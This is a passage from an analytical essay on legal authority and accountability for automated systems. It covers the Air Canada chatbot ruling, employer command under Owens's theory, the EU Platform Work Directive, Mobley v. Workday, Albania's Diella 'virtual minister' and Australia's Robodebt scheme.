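McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, ordered it to rescind them, and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she also certified the Authors Guild case as a class action, so the ruling also protects scholars who were not named plaintiffs.

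The judge did not order the government to pay. Contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 generally belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, which has no general power to set aside unconstitutional decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court suspended parts of other judges' orders in grant cases for reasons related to this division. She concluded that she could undo the cancellations, but that scholars might need to sue again in the other court to enforce payment. Kadetsky's grant is legally restored, but she could still have trouble collecting the money. Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that a federal appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2026, in a case involving the Environmental Protection Agency. It ruled against a mass freeze but held that agencies can't be forced to pay out grants.

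The ruling also did not cover the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The judge had dismissed the claims about those closures in 2025, and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) appealed that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

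On 6 July 2026 the government appealed against the main ruling to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In August, the judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers win a share, though they had asked for 15%. The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

Other courts have not settled the free speech question. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about cancelled grants to University of California researchers. Declining to hear a case doesn't mean the Court agrees with the lower court's ruling. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeal judges in another case questioned whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination.

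If the Second Circuit upholds only the finding that DOGE lacked authority, a chairperson could perhaps try to cancel the scholars' grants again. If it upholds either of the constitutional findings, no chairperson could cancel them again on the ground found unconstitutional.

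## Firms: an airline's chatbot and an employer's software

Air Canada, like the American government in the humanities case, tried to avoid responsibility for what a chatbot had written. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the reply included a link to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

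Moffatt bought flights there and back at full price and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, the day before the return flight. The airline didn't pay. One of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "remarkable". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and Air Canada responsible for all the information there. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the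 airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

### Binding yourself and binding someone else

Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. This was negligent misrepresentation, so he didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding offer or changed the airline's policy. He also didn't ask whether anyone at the airline had reached the conclusion in the chatbot's reply. The Australian judges did ask the equivalent question about the tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich when they held that the letter did not bind the office.

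The chatbot's reply bound the airline in the sense that the airline had to compensate Moffatt for the loss, but it placed no duty on Moffatt, who could have ignored it and flown at full price, or not flown at all.

Suppose the chatbot had instead told Moffatt, after the trip, to pay C$50 for handling the application. Air Canada would have been just as responsible for that message, but Moffatt would have owed the money only if the contract allowed the charge. A firm can incur a debt through its own carelessness, but it can't impose one on a customer that way, because the customer has done nothing to incur it.

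The tribunal issued the only order in the case, and it made two arithmetic errors in its decision. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which is C$10 more than the total in the decision, and the decision also overstates the reduced fare for the outward flight by C$10. By the tribunal's own method, the damages should have been C$20 higher. Unless someone had the order corrected, Air Canada still had to pay C$812.02, because a tribunal's order can bind even when the sum is wrong. The chatbot's mistake cost the airline money because a customer believed it, though nobody was obliged to obey it.

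Firms have some control over people who use their property. Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, points out that an owner can keep people out or set conditions on what they use, but can't direct them to do things. A host may tell a guest to stay out of the study, but not to clean it. An airline's software could likewise block someone from the airline's website, but it would have no authority to give that person tasks, which a firm can generally assign only to its employees.

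### Why an employee has to obey

Owens defines commanding someone as communicating the intention to give them a new duty by that very communication. Employers claim to do this every day. They can also punish staff, for example with bad shifts or dismissal, but Owens thinks most firms would run badly if their staff complied only out of fear.

Owens asks what a worker has to agree to before an employer's order can create a duty. An ordinary promise isn't enough. A builder who promises to renovate a kitchen by June has a duty to do it, but if the contract doesn't say where to begin, he can refuse the customer's order to start with the ceiling without breaking the contract. An employee, however, has promised to follow instructions that nobody has thought of yet. Owens calls this the acceptance of agency, in which the worker agrees to act for the employer and the employer takes responsibility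 for what the worker does on its orders.

According to Owens, who draws on the economist Ronald Coase, firms want this arrangement because renegotiating every change of plan would cost too much. A warehouse manager whose lorry is late can send people to another bay without bargaining with each of them. Even a foolish order can bind employees for the same reason, since the manager would have to bargain again if they only had to obey orders they agreed with.

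Owens conjectures that nobody can give another person a duty simply by telling him to do something without also taking responsibility for his doing it. If a firm orders an employee to dismiss a colleague who may not deserve it, the employee is responsible for breaking the news tactfully, but the firm has to justify the dismissal.

Owens's conjecture comes closer than Darwall's theory to the claim that authority requires an accountable institution, because it makes taking responsibility part of giving an order. Darwall needed a further argument to show that the sergeant owed the private anything. But Owens's conjecture makes responsibility necessary for authority, not sufficient, so it doesn't imply that Air Canada could command its customers. It also concerns who must justify the employee's act, and an employer could accept that burden without explaining its orders to the employee or correcting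 bad ones.

### Shifts and delivery rounds

A supermarket uses a program to draw up its roster, and the program puts a cashier on the early Saturday shift. No manager chose her. If she has a duty to turn up, she owes it to the supermarket, because she agreed to work the hours her employer set and a manager told the staff to follow the roster.

Her duty is limited by the supermarket's own authority. If her contract excludes Sundays, she has no duty to work a Sunday shift, whether it appears on the roster or in a manager's note. Owens gives the example of a boss who tells an employee to drive the company van at twice the speed limit. The employee has no duty to obey, and if he speeds anyway, he is responsible for it. The same must be true when a routing program allows 20 minutes for a delivery that takes 35 at legal speeds.

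Within these limits, the program's instructions can be binding even if they aren't the best ones. On Owens's account, a driver who knows a quicker sequence for her deliveries may still have to follow the app. Even an instruction given for a bad reason can be binding. If the program gives the worst shifts to older staff, the assignment wrongs them partly because they have to work those shifts.

Owens defines a command by the intention behind it, which raises a difficulty because a roster program may have no intentions. But the manager who told everyone to follow the roster did have an intention, and the program only fills in the names and hours, so it is an instrument, like a traffic signal. If the manager had told staff to follow any instruction from an AI system, the manager would have decided much less, and it would be less clear that the supermarket was still giving the orders.

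Owens's conjecture suggests testing this by seeing whether the firm accepts responsibility for what people do on the system's instructions. Suppose a warehouse system tells a worker to pull a box from the bottom of a stack, and the stack falls. If the firm says he should have used his own judgement, it is treating the instruction as advice, so it can't consistently discipline the next worker for disobeying the same system.

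Workers also have to judge whether an order is within the employer's authority, and Owens holds them responsible if they get this wrong. A worker who doubts a foreman's order can ask him whether he really means it, but one who gets her tasks through a headset may have nobody to ask, even though she bears the same risk.

### Couriers and a decision by a human being

Delivery and taxi platforms direct people through an app but typically treat them as self-employed. If a courier really is an independent contractor, Owens's account implies that she has no general duty to obey the app. Once she accepts a delivery, she has promised to make it. When the app sends her another, the risk of losing her account gives her a strong reason to accept, but not a duty. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that, in research across a dozen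 countries, drivers accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, presumes that someone is an employee when the facts, including the platform's use of automated systems, show that the platform directs and controls the work. If the platform can't prove otherwise, the courier gains an employee's protections, such as the minimum wage, but she may also turn out to have a duty to follow instructions that the platform had called optional. Whether she has that duty in Owens's sense would depend on what she actually agreed to when she signed up, which a court's ruling about her status can't change.

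Under Article 10(5), any decision by a platform to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment", must be "taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, and its wording makes no exceptions.

Under the directive, platforms may still use software to assign deliveries, set pay and issue most everyday instructions, but only a person may impose the most severe sanctions. It will sometimes be hard to tell which decisions fall into that group. If a program sends a courier no work for three weeks because she refused too many orders, her account stays open but she earns nothing, and a court could well consider that as bad as a suspension.

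Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act lets a computer decide, provided that someone is responsible for its operation. Article 10(5) requires a person to decide but doesn't say who, or make that person answer to the courier. Other provisions make the platform answer instead. If an automated system helped produce a suspension, the platform must give written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect, provide a contact person who can discuss the decision, and reply to a request for review within two weeks. These rights to reasons and review don't cover some self-employed people whom another EU regulation treats as business users.

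EU data protection law already restricts purely automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. The drivers were suspected of fraud or had received low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

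Involving a person doesn't necessarily satisfy the law either. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). A platform that had an employee click "confirm" on every suspension would risk the same finding under Article 10(5).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and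 Denmark, that had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

The directive is addressed to member states, so a courier generally can't enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform until her country passes a law implementing it. In most of the EU, she still has to rely on data protection law or on national rules that already existed.

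Subcontracting makes it harder to say whose orders a courier is following. If she has a contract with a small delivery firm but works through a large platform's app, she has agreed to obey the firm, not the platform. The app's instructions can bind her only because the firm told her to follow them, yet the firm may have no control over the app. The directive requires states to protect such workers as well as those whom platforms hire directly, and to make clear who has an employer's obligations. The German government has been considering whether to require platforms to employ their couriers themselves, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, think a ban on subcontracted labour would help in food delivery. Under a ban, the courier would at least have agreed to work for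 the company that runs the app.

### A supplier between the employer and the applicant

Employers also use other companies' software to decide whom to hire. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of his case go ahead. Workday was not the employer he had hoped to work for, so he needed another ground for suing it. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, he argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer.

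Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. American discrimination law covers employers' agents so that an employer can't escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else. The agent can itself be liable if it has taken over functions that employers traditionally perform. Lin thought Mobley had met this test by alleging that Workday's customers delegated work such as rejecting applicants to its tools. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, she noted the allegation that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

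Lin described employers as delegating functions to tools, but the agent in the case is the company. The ruling doesn't treat a program as a delegate that could itself be held responsible.

Her distinction fits Owens's account quite well. He thinks employees can pass responsibility to the employer when they carry out its orders, but not when they act within their jobs without instructions. If an employer asks for drivers and a supplier's program rejects everyone without a licence, the supplier can reasonably say it did what the employer wanted. The supplier bears more responsibility if the program itself determines which applicants look promising.

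Treating the supplier as an agent means a second company may have to answer for a rejection, but it gives neither company authority over the applicant, who has no instruction to obey. The employer has used its freedom not to hire someone, and the case is about whether the supplier's tools helped it do so unlawfully.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from practices that put older people at a disadvantage without singling them out, but Lin disagreed. On 22 June she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California,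 as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that Workday could not immediately appeal the age ruling. There appears to have been no later decision by early December.

### Is a firm's accountability enough?

A firm usually doesn't need statutory authority to act, whereas a tax office has to show that a statute gave it the power it used. The tax office answers to a parliament as well as to the courts, while a firm is held to account mainly through its contracts, the ordinary courts and regulators. A firm may also put its own interests first in a way that officials may not. If a supermarket changes its opening hours, its staff may have to work different shifts even though the change benefits only the owners.

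There is still a good argument that a firm needs less accountability than a tax office before people have a duty to obey it. Employees agreed to take the firm's orders and can leave, whereas taxpayers usually did not agree to the tax and can't opt out. Courts often make employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employer was not at fault. Taking legal action against a firm can also be fairly simple, as it was for Moffatt, who had no lawyer and won 15 months after the flights.

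But a worker may not be able to afford to leave. Owens thinks that people in a modern economy can usually choose whom to work for. He says that employment under capitalism may at least be voluntary in ideal conditions, even if some doubt that it is really free. Many couriers' conditions are far from ideal. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one. People this poor may accept whatever terms a platform sets, so their acceptance probably doesn't give it much authority.

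Accountability can also come too late. Uber's drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020, and the fine came six years later. A Swiss group that helped them is still preparing a claim for compensation. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. Workers who are cleared may get their accounts back, but that doesn't by itself replace the income they lost in the meantime.

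These objections are much stronger for couriers with little choice of work than for the supermarket cashier. If she freely agreed to work the hours the store set, and a manager can correct the roster before Saturday, it is hard to see why her duty to turn up should depend on whether a person or a program made the roster. She has a better case for refusing if the manager tells her that the system doesn't allow changes and that nobody at the store is responsible for it. She agreed to take orders from an employer that would take responsibility for them, and the supermarket would no longer be taking it.

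## Albania: an AI system named as a minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, which covers what public bodies buy from private firms. A program that draws up a supermarket's roster has no rank and doesn't need one. If Diella's title was genuine, however, it would hold an office of its own and would not have to borrow authority from anyone.

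Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people navigate the site and get official documents. The government created it in cooperation with Microsoft, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025). Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible" as a minister, the German broadcaster DW reported.

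### What the president signed

On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama as prime minister. Article 2, in AI World's translation, makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence" called Diella. The decree therefore gives Rama a task but doesn't appoint Diella to any post.

Three days later Begaj approved the cabinet, and DW noted that Diella was not among its 16 members. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, however, described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not describe Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

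Rama also kept to the narrow reading in parliament. On 18 September, as deputies met to vote on the new government, a video avatar of Diella addressed them during Rama's own speaking time, which a real minister would hardly have needed. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that he gave it the floor on the grounds that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities.

### What a minister has to be able to do

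In its speech, the avatar argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). That may be so, but the constitution does set requirements for ministers. They must be eligible for election to parliament, take an oath before the president on taking office, answer deputies' questions, and run their part of the government under their own responsibility.

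Diella can produce the words of a minister's oath, and it might answer deputies' questions more fully than many ministers do. But an oath matters because other people can later hold the minister to it. If Diella ranked the wrong bidder first and a deputy asked why, its answer might be accurate, yet nobody's career or liberty would depend on it. Rama could switch the system off and bring back a corrected version the next day.

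It is unclear what would count as the same minister remaining in office. If parliament approved Diella in September and engineers replaced the underlying model in March, the avatar would keep its name and face, but the deputies would never have voted on the system that now ranks the bids.

Belinda Balluku's case shows what liability involves for a human being. Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime suspended her as deputy prime minister and energy minister. Rama took the matter to the Constitutional Court, whose *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026) names him as the applicant. According to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026), the suspension stayed in force, but the court gave no substantive ruling on whether it was lawful.

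Her case also shows how hard it can be to hold a minister to account. Alfapress' *The "Balluku" case and the constitutional doubts about a decision without precedent* says it was the first time in 34 years that Albanian courts had suspended a minister. Cabinet members have the same immunity as deputies, and parliament has sometimes refused to lift it. But the anti-corruption court could at least suspend a person, whereas suspending Diella would stop a program and leave everyone who had chosen, built or adjusted it in their jobs.

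Parliament could remove some of the legal obstacles by amending the constitution and giving an AI system legal personality, which companies already have. But a company acts through directors and staff whom a court can question or punish, so even if Diella had legal personality, investigators might still have to turn to the people who run it. Even if a future system could itself answer for its actions, parliament would need a way to question it and a way to remove it that involved more than restarting a server.

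### The case the opposition lost

In the Constitutional Court, 39 deputies of the opposition Democratic Party challenged Article 2 and a sentence in the decree appointing the cabinet. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or any law. They said this also bypassed the guarantees that apply to appointing a minister.

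The court considered the case on the documents in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement. The judges first stated the principle that using AI can't change the constitutional rules on who exercises public power and who answers for it, and that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace such powers.

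The judges then found that they could not review the decrees. The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the 39 deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also check whether someone was eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no office-holder in this case, whatever the decrees called Diella.

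The court's full reasons came out on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program with no legal capacity or rights, used as a tool for processing data in public tenders. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility for what it does. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

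The deputies therefore lost largely because the court thought Diella was not a minister. Rama's critics had been saying something close to this for a year. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that the system wasn't really part of the government.

The dissenters' result still has some merit. The decrees remain in force and still refer to a "virtual minister", so an official who receives a ranking from Diella may think it is binding. On the majority's reasoning, it is hard to see who could get those words removed. However, a firm that lost a contract because an official treated Diella's ranking as an order could challenge the award and cite the court's principle that a tool can't hold public power.

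### Who awards the contracts

There is no sign that Diella had awarded a contract by early December 2026, when the government was still describing the system's procurement work as something to come. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, said the aim was to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages procurement, to give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical help.

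Rama presented that body's new way of working on 17 November 2026. According to the government's summary in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the body will plan and carry out purchases for ministries, and technology will support every step, but people will continue to make the decisions. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that a second avatar, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Rama said losing bidders would be able to go through the process by hand, page by page, so that nothing would stay hidden behind Diella's screen.

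About a week earlier, in Paris, he had set a goal of running public procurement entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). He could mean both things if software prepares the tender, checks the documents and scores the bids, and an official then makes the award. But an official who comes in only at the end, with a ranking and no time to read the bids, has very little left to decide.

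The available evidence suggests that ministries and their officials are the ones who sign. Albania's official gazette, Fletorja Zyrtare (2026), lists an order of 7 January 2026 in which the finance minister delegated the powers of the head of the contracting authority (the public body that runs a tender). The minister could not have delegated these powers if they had passed to Diella four months earlier. There appears to be no similar order delegating powers to Diella.

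### Neither minister nor deputy

Diella does not hold the office of minister, and the decree does not make it Rama's delegate either. Rama has spoken of Diella as if it would act on his government's behalf, but the decree makes him responsible for it without giving it any power to exercise. By contrast, Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act makes an officer responsible for a computer's operation and also permits the computer to decide.

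Rama also may not have had the power to delegate contract awards. When the finance ministry buys office furniture, the ministry, as the contracting authority, seems to have the power to choose the supplier. If the prime minister can't award that contract himself, he can't authorise a program to award it for him.

The adoption model fits what the government now describes. Suppose a ministry wants 200 hospital beds, Diella ranks the bids, and an official with the power to award the contract examines the ranking and accepts it. The award is then the ministry's, and the losing firms must respect it unless they get it overturned. If Diella only sorts bids by price under a published rule, it is closer to a traffic signal. The court's word "instrument" covers both arrangements, because the judges only had to decide whether Diella held an office, not how closely an official must examine a ranking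 before it becomes the ministry's decision.

An AI system that drafts a ministry's evaluations doesn't get a share of the ministry's power, though Rama's talk of ministers obscures this. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant an AI assistant for each of his party's members of parliament. Drafting a deputy's questions wouldn't give an assistant a share of the deputy's vote either.

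### Fewer people to bribe

The government's argument for Diella would apply even if the system weren't called a minister. Suppose five officials evaluate the bids for the hospital beds. A dishonest supplier can bribe any of them, threaten them, or offer a job to a relative. A program has no use for a bribe and no relatives to favour. It can also apply the same criteria to every bid and record each step, which would make favouritism easier to spot. This is a serious argument in a country where corruption has been a leading political issue for decades. Pointing out that officials can be held to account doesn't answer it if they seldom are.

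But a supplier who can't bribe the evaluators may try to bribe the people who control the program. In a hypothetical tender, Diella gives up to 70 points for price and 30 for quality. One firm gets 70 for price and 20 for quality, a total of 90, and its rival gets 63 and 25, a total of 88. Someone with access to the system could make the rival win by adding only three points to its quality score. If the same person can adjust how the system scores quality in every tender, bribing them could be worth more than bribing five officials in one ministry.

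This is why the criminal investigation of officials at the state agency that built Diella matters. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls the system a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation doesn't prove that the officials are guilty or that anyone tampered with Diella, but it does weaken the claim that the system takes people out of the process. Rama answers for how Diella functions, but he and the official who accepts its ranking presumably have to rely on technical staff to tell them whether it functions properly. If the staff are dishonest, the official may have full legal power to award the contract but no good grounds for trusting the ranking.

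The investigation also shows that prosecutors can question the agency's officials, search their offices and charge them. Replacing a ministry's five evaluators with Diella would, as the government argues, remove five people who might take a bribe, but those same people might also report a colleague or have to explain a suspicious score. Politicians could find their absence convenient. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes an observer's joke, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot," and reports a worry that such avatars will become scapegoats.

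Rama's promise that losing bidders can check the process by hand would help more with some scores than with others. A firm can confirm that 63 points for price was correct, but it can't confirm 25 points for quality if a learned model produced the number and nobody can say what would have earned 28. Someone at the ministry would have to be able to defend such a score in their own words.

The ministry could instead keep its evaluators and have Diella score the same bids separately. A dishonest supplier would then have to corrupt both the officials and the people who run Diella, or leave a difference between the two rankings that an official would have to explain. This would save less money than replacing the evaluators, and innocent differences between the rankings would take time to resolve. But the ministry would benefit from Diella's resistance to bribery and still have officials whom a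 court could question.

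## When the responsible person does not answer: Robodebt and studies of human oversight

Under the Albanian decree, Edi Rama answers for Diella, and officials will presumably sign the contracts it helps award. Australia had stronger arrangements for Robodebt, the scheme that automatically issued welfare debts between 2015 and 2019. Ministers answered to Parliament for it, a tribunal heard appeals against the debts, and an ombudsman investigated complaints. The government still demanded money from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and continued for almost three years after the scheme's problems became well known.

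### How averaging produced a debt

People on unemployment or student benefits in Australia have to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits depend on those earnings. The tax office's records come from employers and often show only a person's total pay over a year. Robodebt spread this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. She earns nothing while she is on the benefit, so the $6,500 the government pays her is the right amount. Averaging spreads her $26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which makes $1,000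 a fortnight. Someone who really earned that much would lose $450 of the benefit each fortnight, so the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. It sends her a demand for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only for the second half of the year. Such uneven income was normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission on Robodebt, wrote on Austaxpolicy that only around 5% of recipients with earnings on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year.

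The department wrote to people before raising a debt, and those who entered the right figure for each fortnight would usually get the right result. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that many people didn't realise they could do this. The early letters left out the helpline number and didn't explain averaging. Some people needed payslips from six or seven years earlier, and the department had stopped using its legal power to get the figures from employers. If someone didn't reply, the system used the average and, at first, automatically added a 10% recovery fee (another $585 in the example).

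Asking for a human review didn't always help. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the system averaged her pay from it over the whole year and produced a debt of $5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. An official reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The department then told her, also by mistake, that she didn't need to do anything more, and eight days later a debt collector demanded the full amount. The debt eventually fell to zero.

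Under the old process, staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so of roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

### Nobody stopped it

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to go ahead. In February 2015 its officials sent the plan to Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, and noted advice that it would need new legislation. He agreed that they should develop it. By early March, the version for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging, and Cabinet approved it.

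The royal commission concluded in 2023 that Morrison should have asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed, and that he failed in his responsibility to make sure the scheme was lawful. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes these findings at length.

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had rejected income averaging about 29 times by the end of May 2017, according to Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government neither appealed to a court nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn that people like them were winning. The department therefore answered to each successful applicant for that person's debt without having to defend the rule that produced it.

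Glenn's investigation could have exposed the legal problem, but in his report he accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had. He mainly recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

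In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. By then it had raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. In 2021 Murphy formally declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied on averaged tax data without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

The Robodebt demands failed because the department had no legal power to make them. They would have failed even if a minister had personally answered every letter, or if a deeming clause had attributed the demands to the department's head. But better accountability could have stopped the department from sending them, because someone with a duty to defend income averaging in public would have had to find a legal basis for it or admit there was none.

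### Who answered in the end

The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and agreed to settle a class action for A$112 million. Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. The royal commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, and the claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew or didn't care that people might be harmed. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, of up to A$548.5 million. It includes money for people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a robodebt contributed to the death. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

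Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the Commonwealth liable for whatever its officials had done. The difficulty would have been proving what individual officials knew.

Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who each headed the Department of Human Services while the scheme was running, but both had already left the public service.

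The royal commission had also referred Morrison, Campbell and four other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, partly because it couldn't impose sanctions, as Katina Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. An independent inspector then found that the NACC's head, Paul Brereton, had committed "officer misconduct" over that decision, according to Johnson (2024) in *Anti-Corruption Commissioner found to have engaged in 'officer misconduct' over Robodebt balldrop*. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

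It found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It referred neither of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was too weak.

The commission cleared Morrison of corruption. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* says that the commission blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments. In a statement on his website (2026), Morrison welcomed this as a rejection of the royal commission's findings about him. But an honest minister can still fail to ask an obvious question, so clearing him of corruption doesn't by itself show that he did his job properly.

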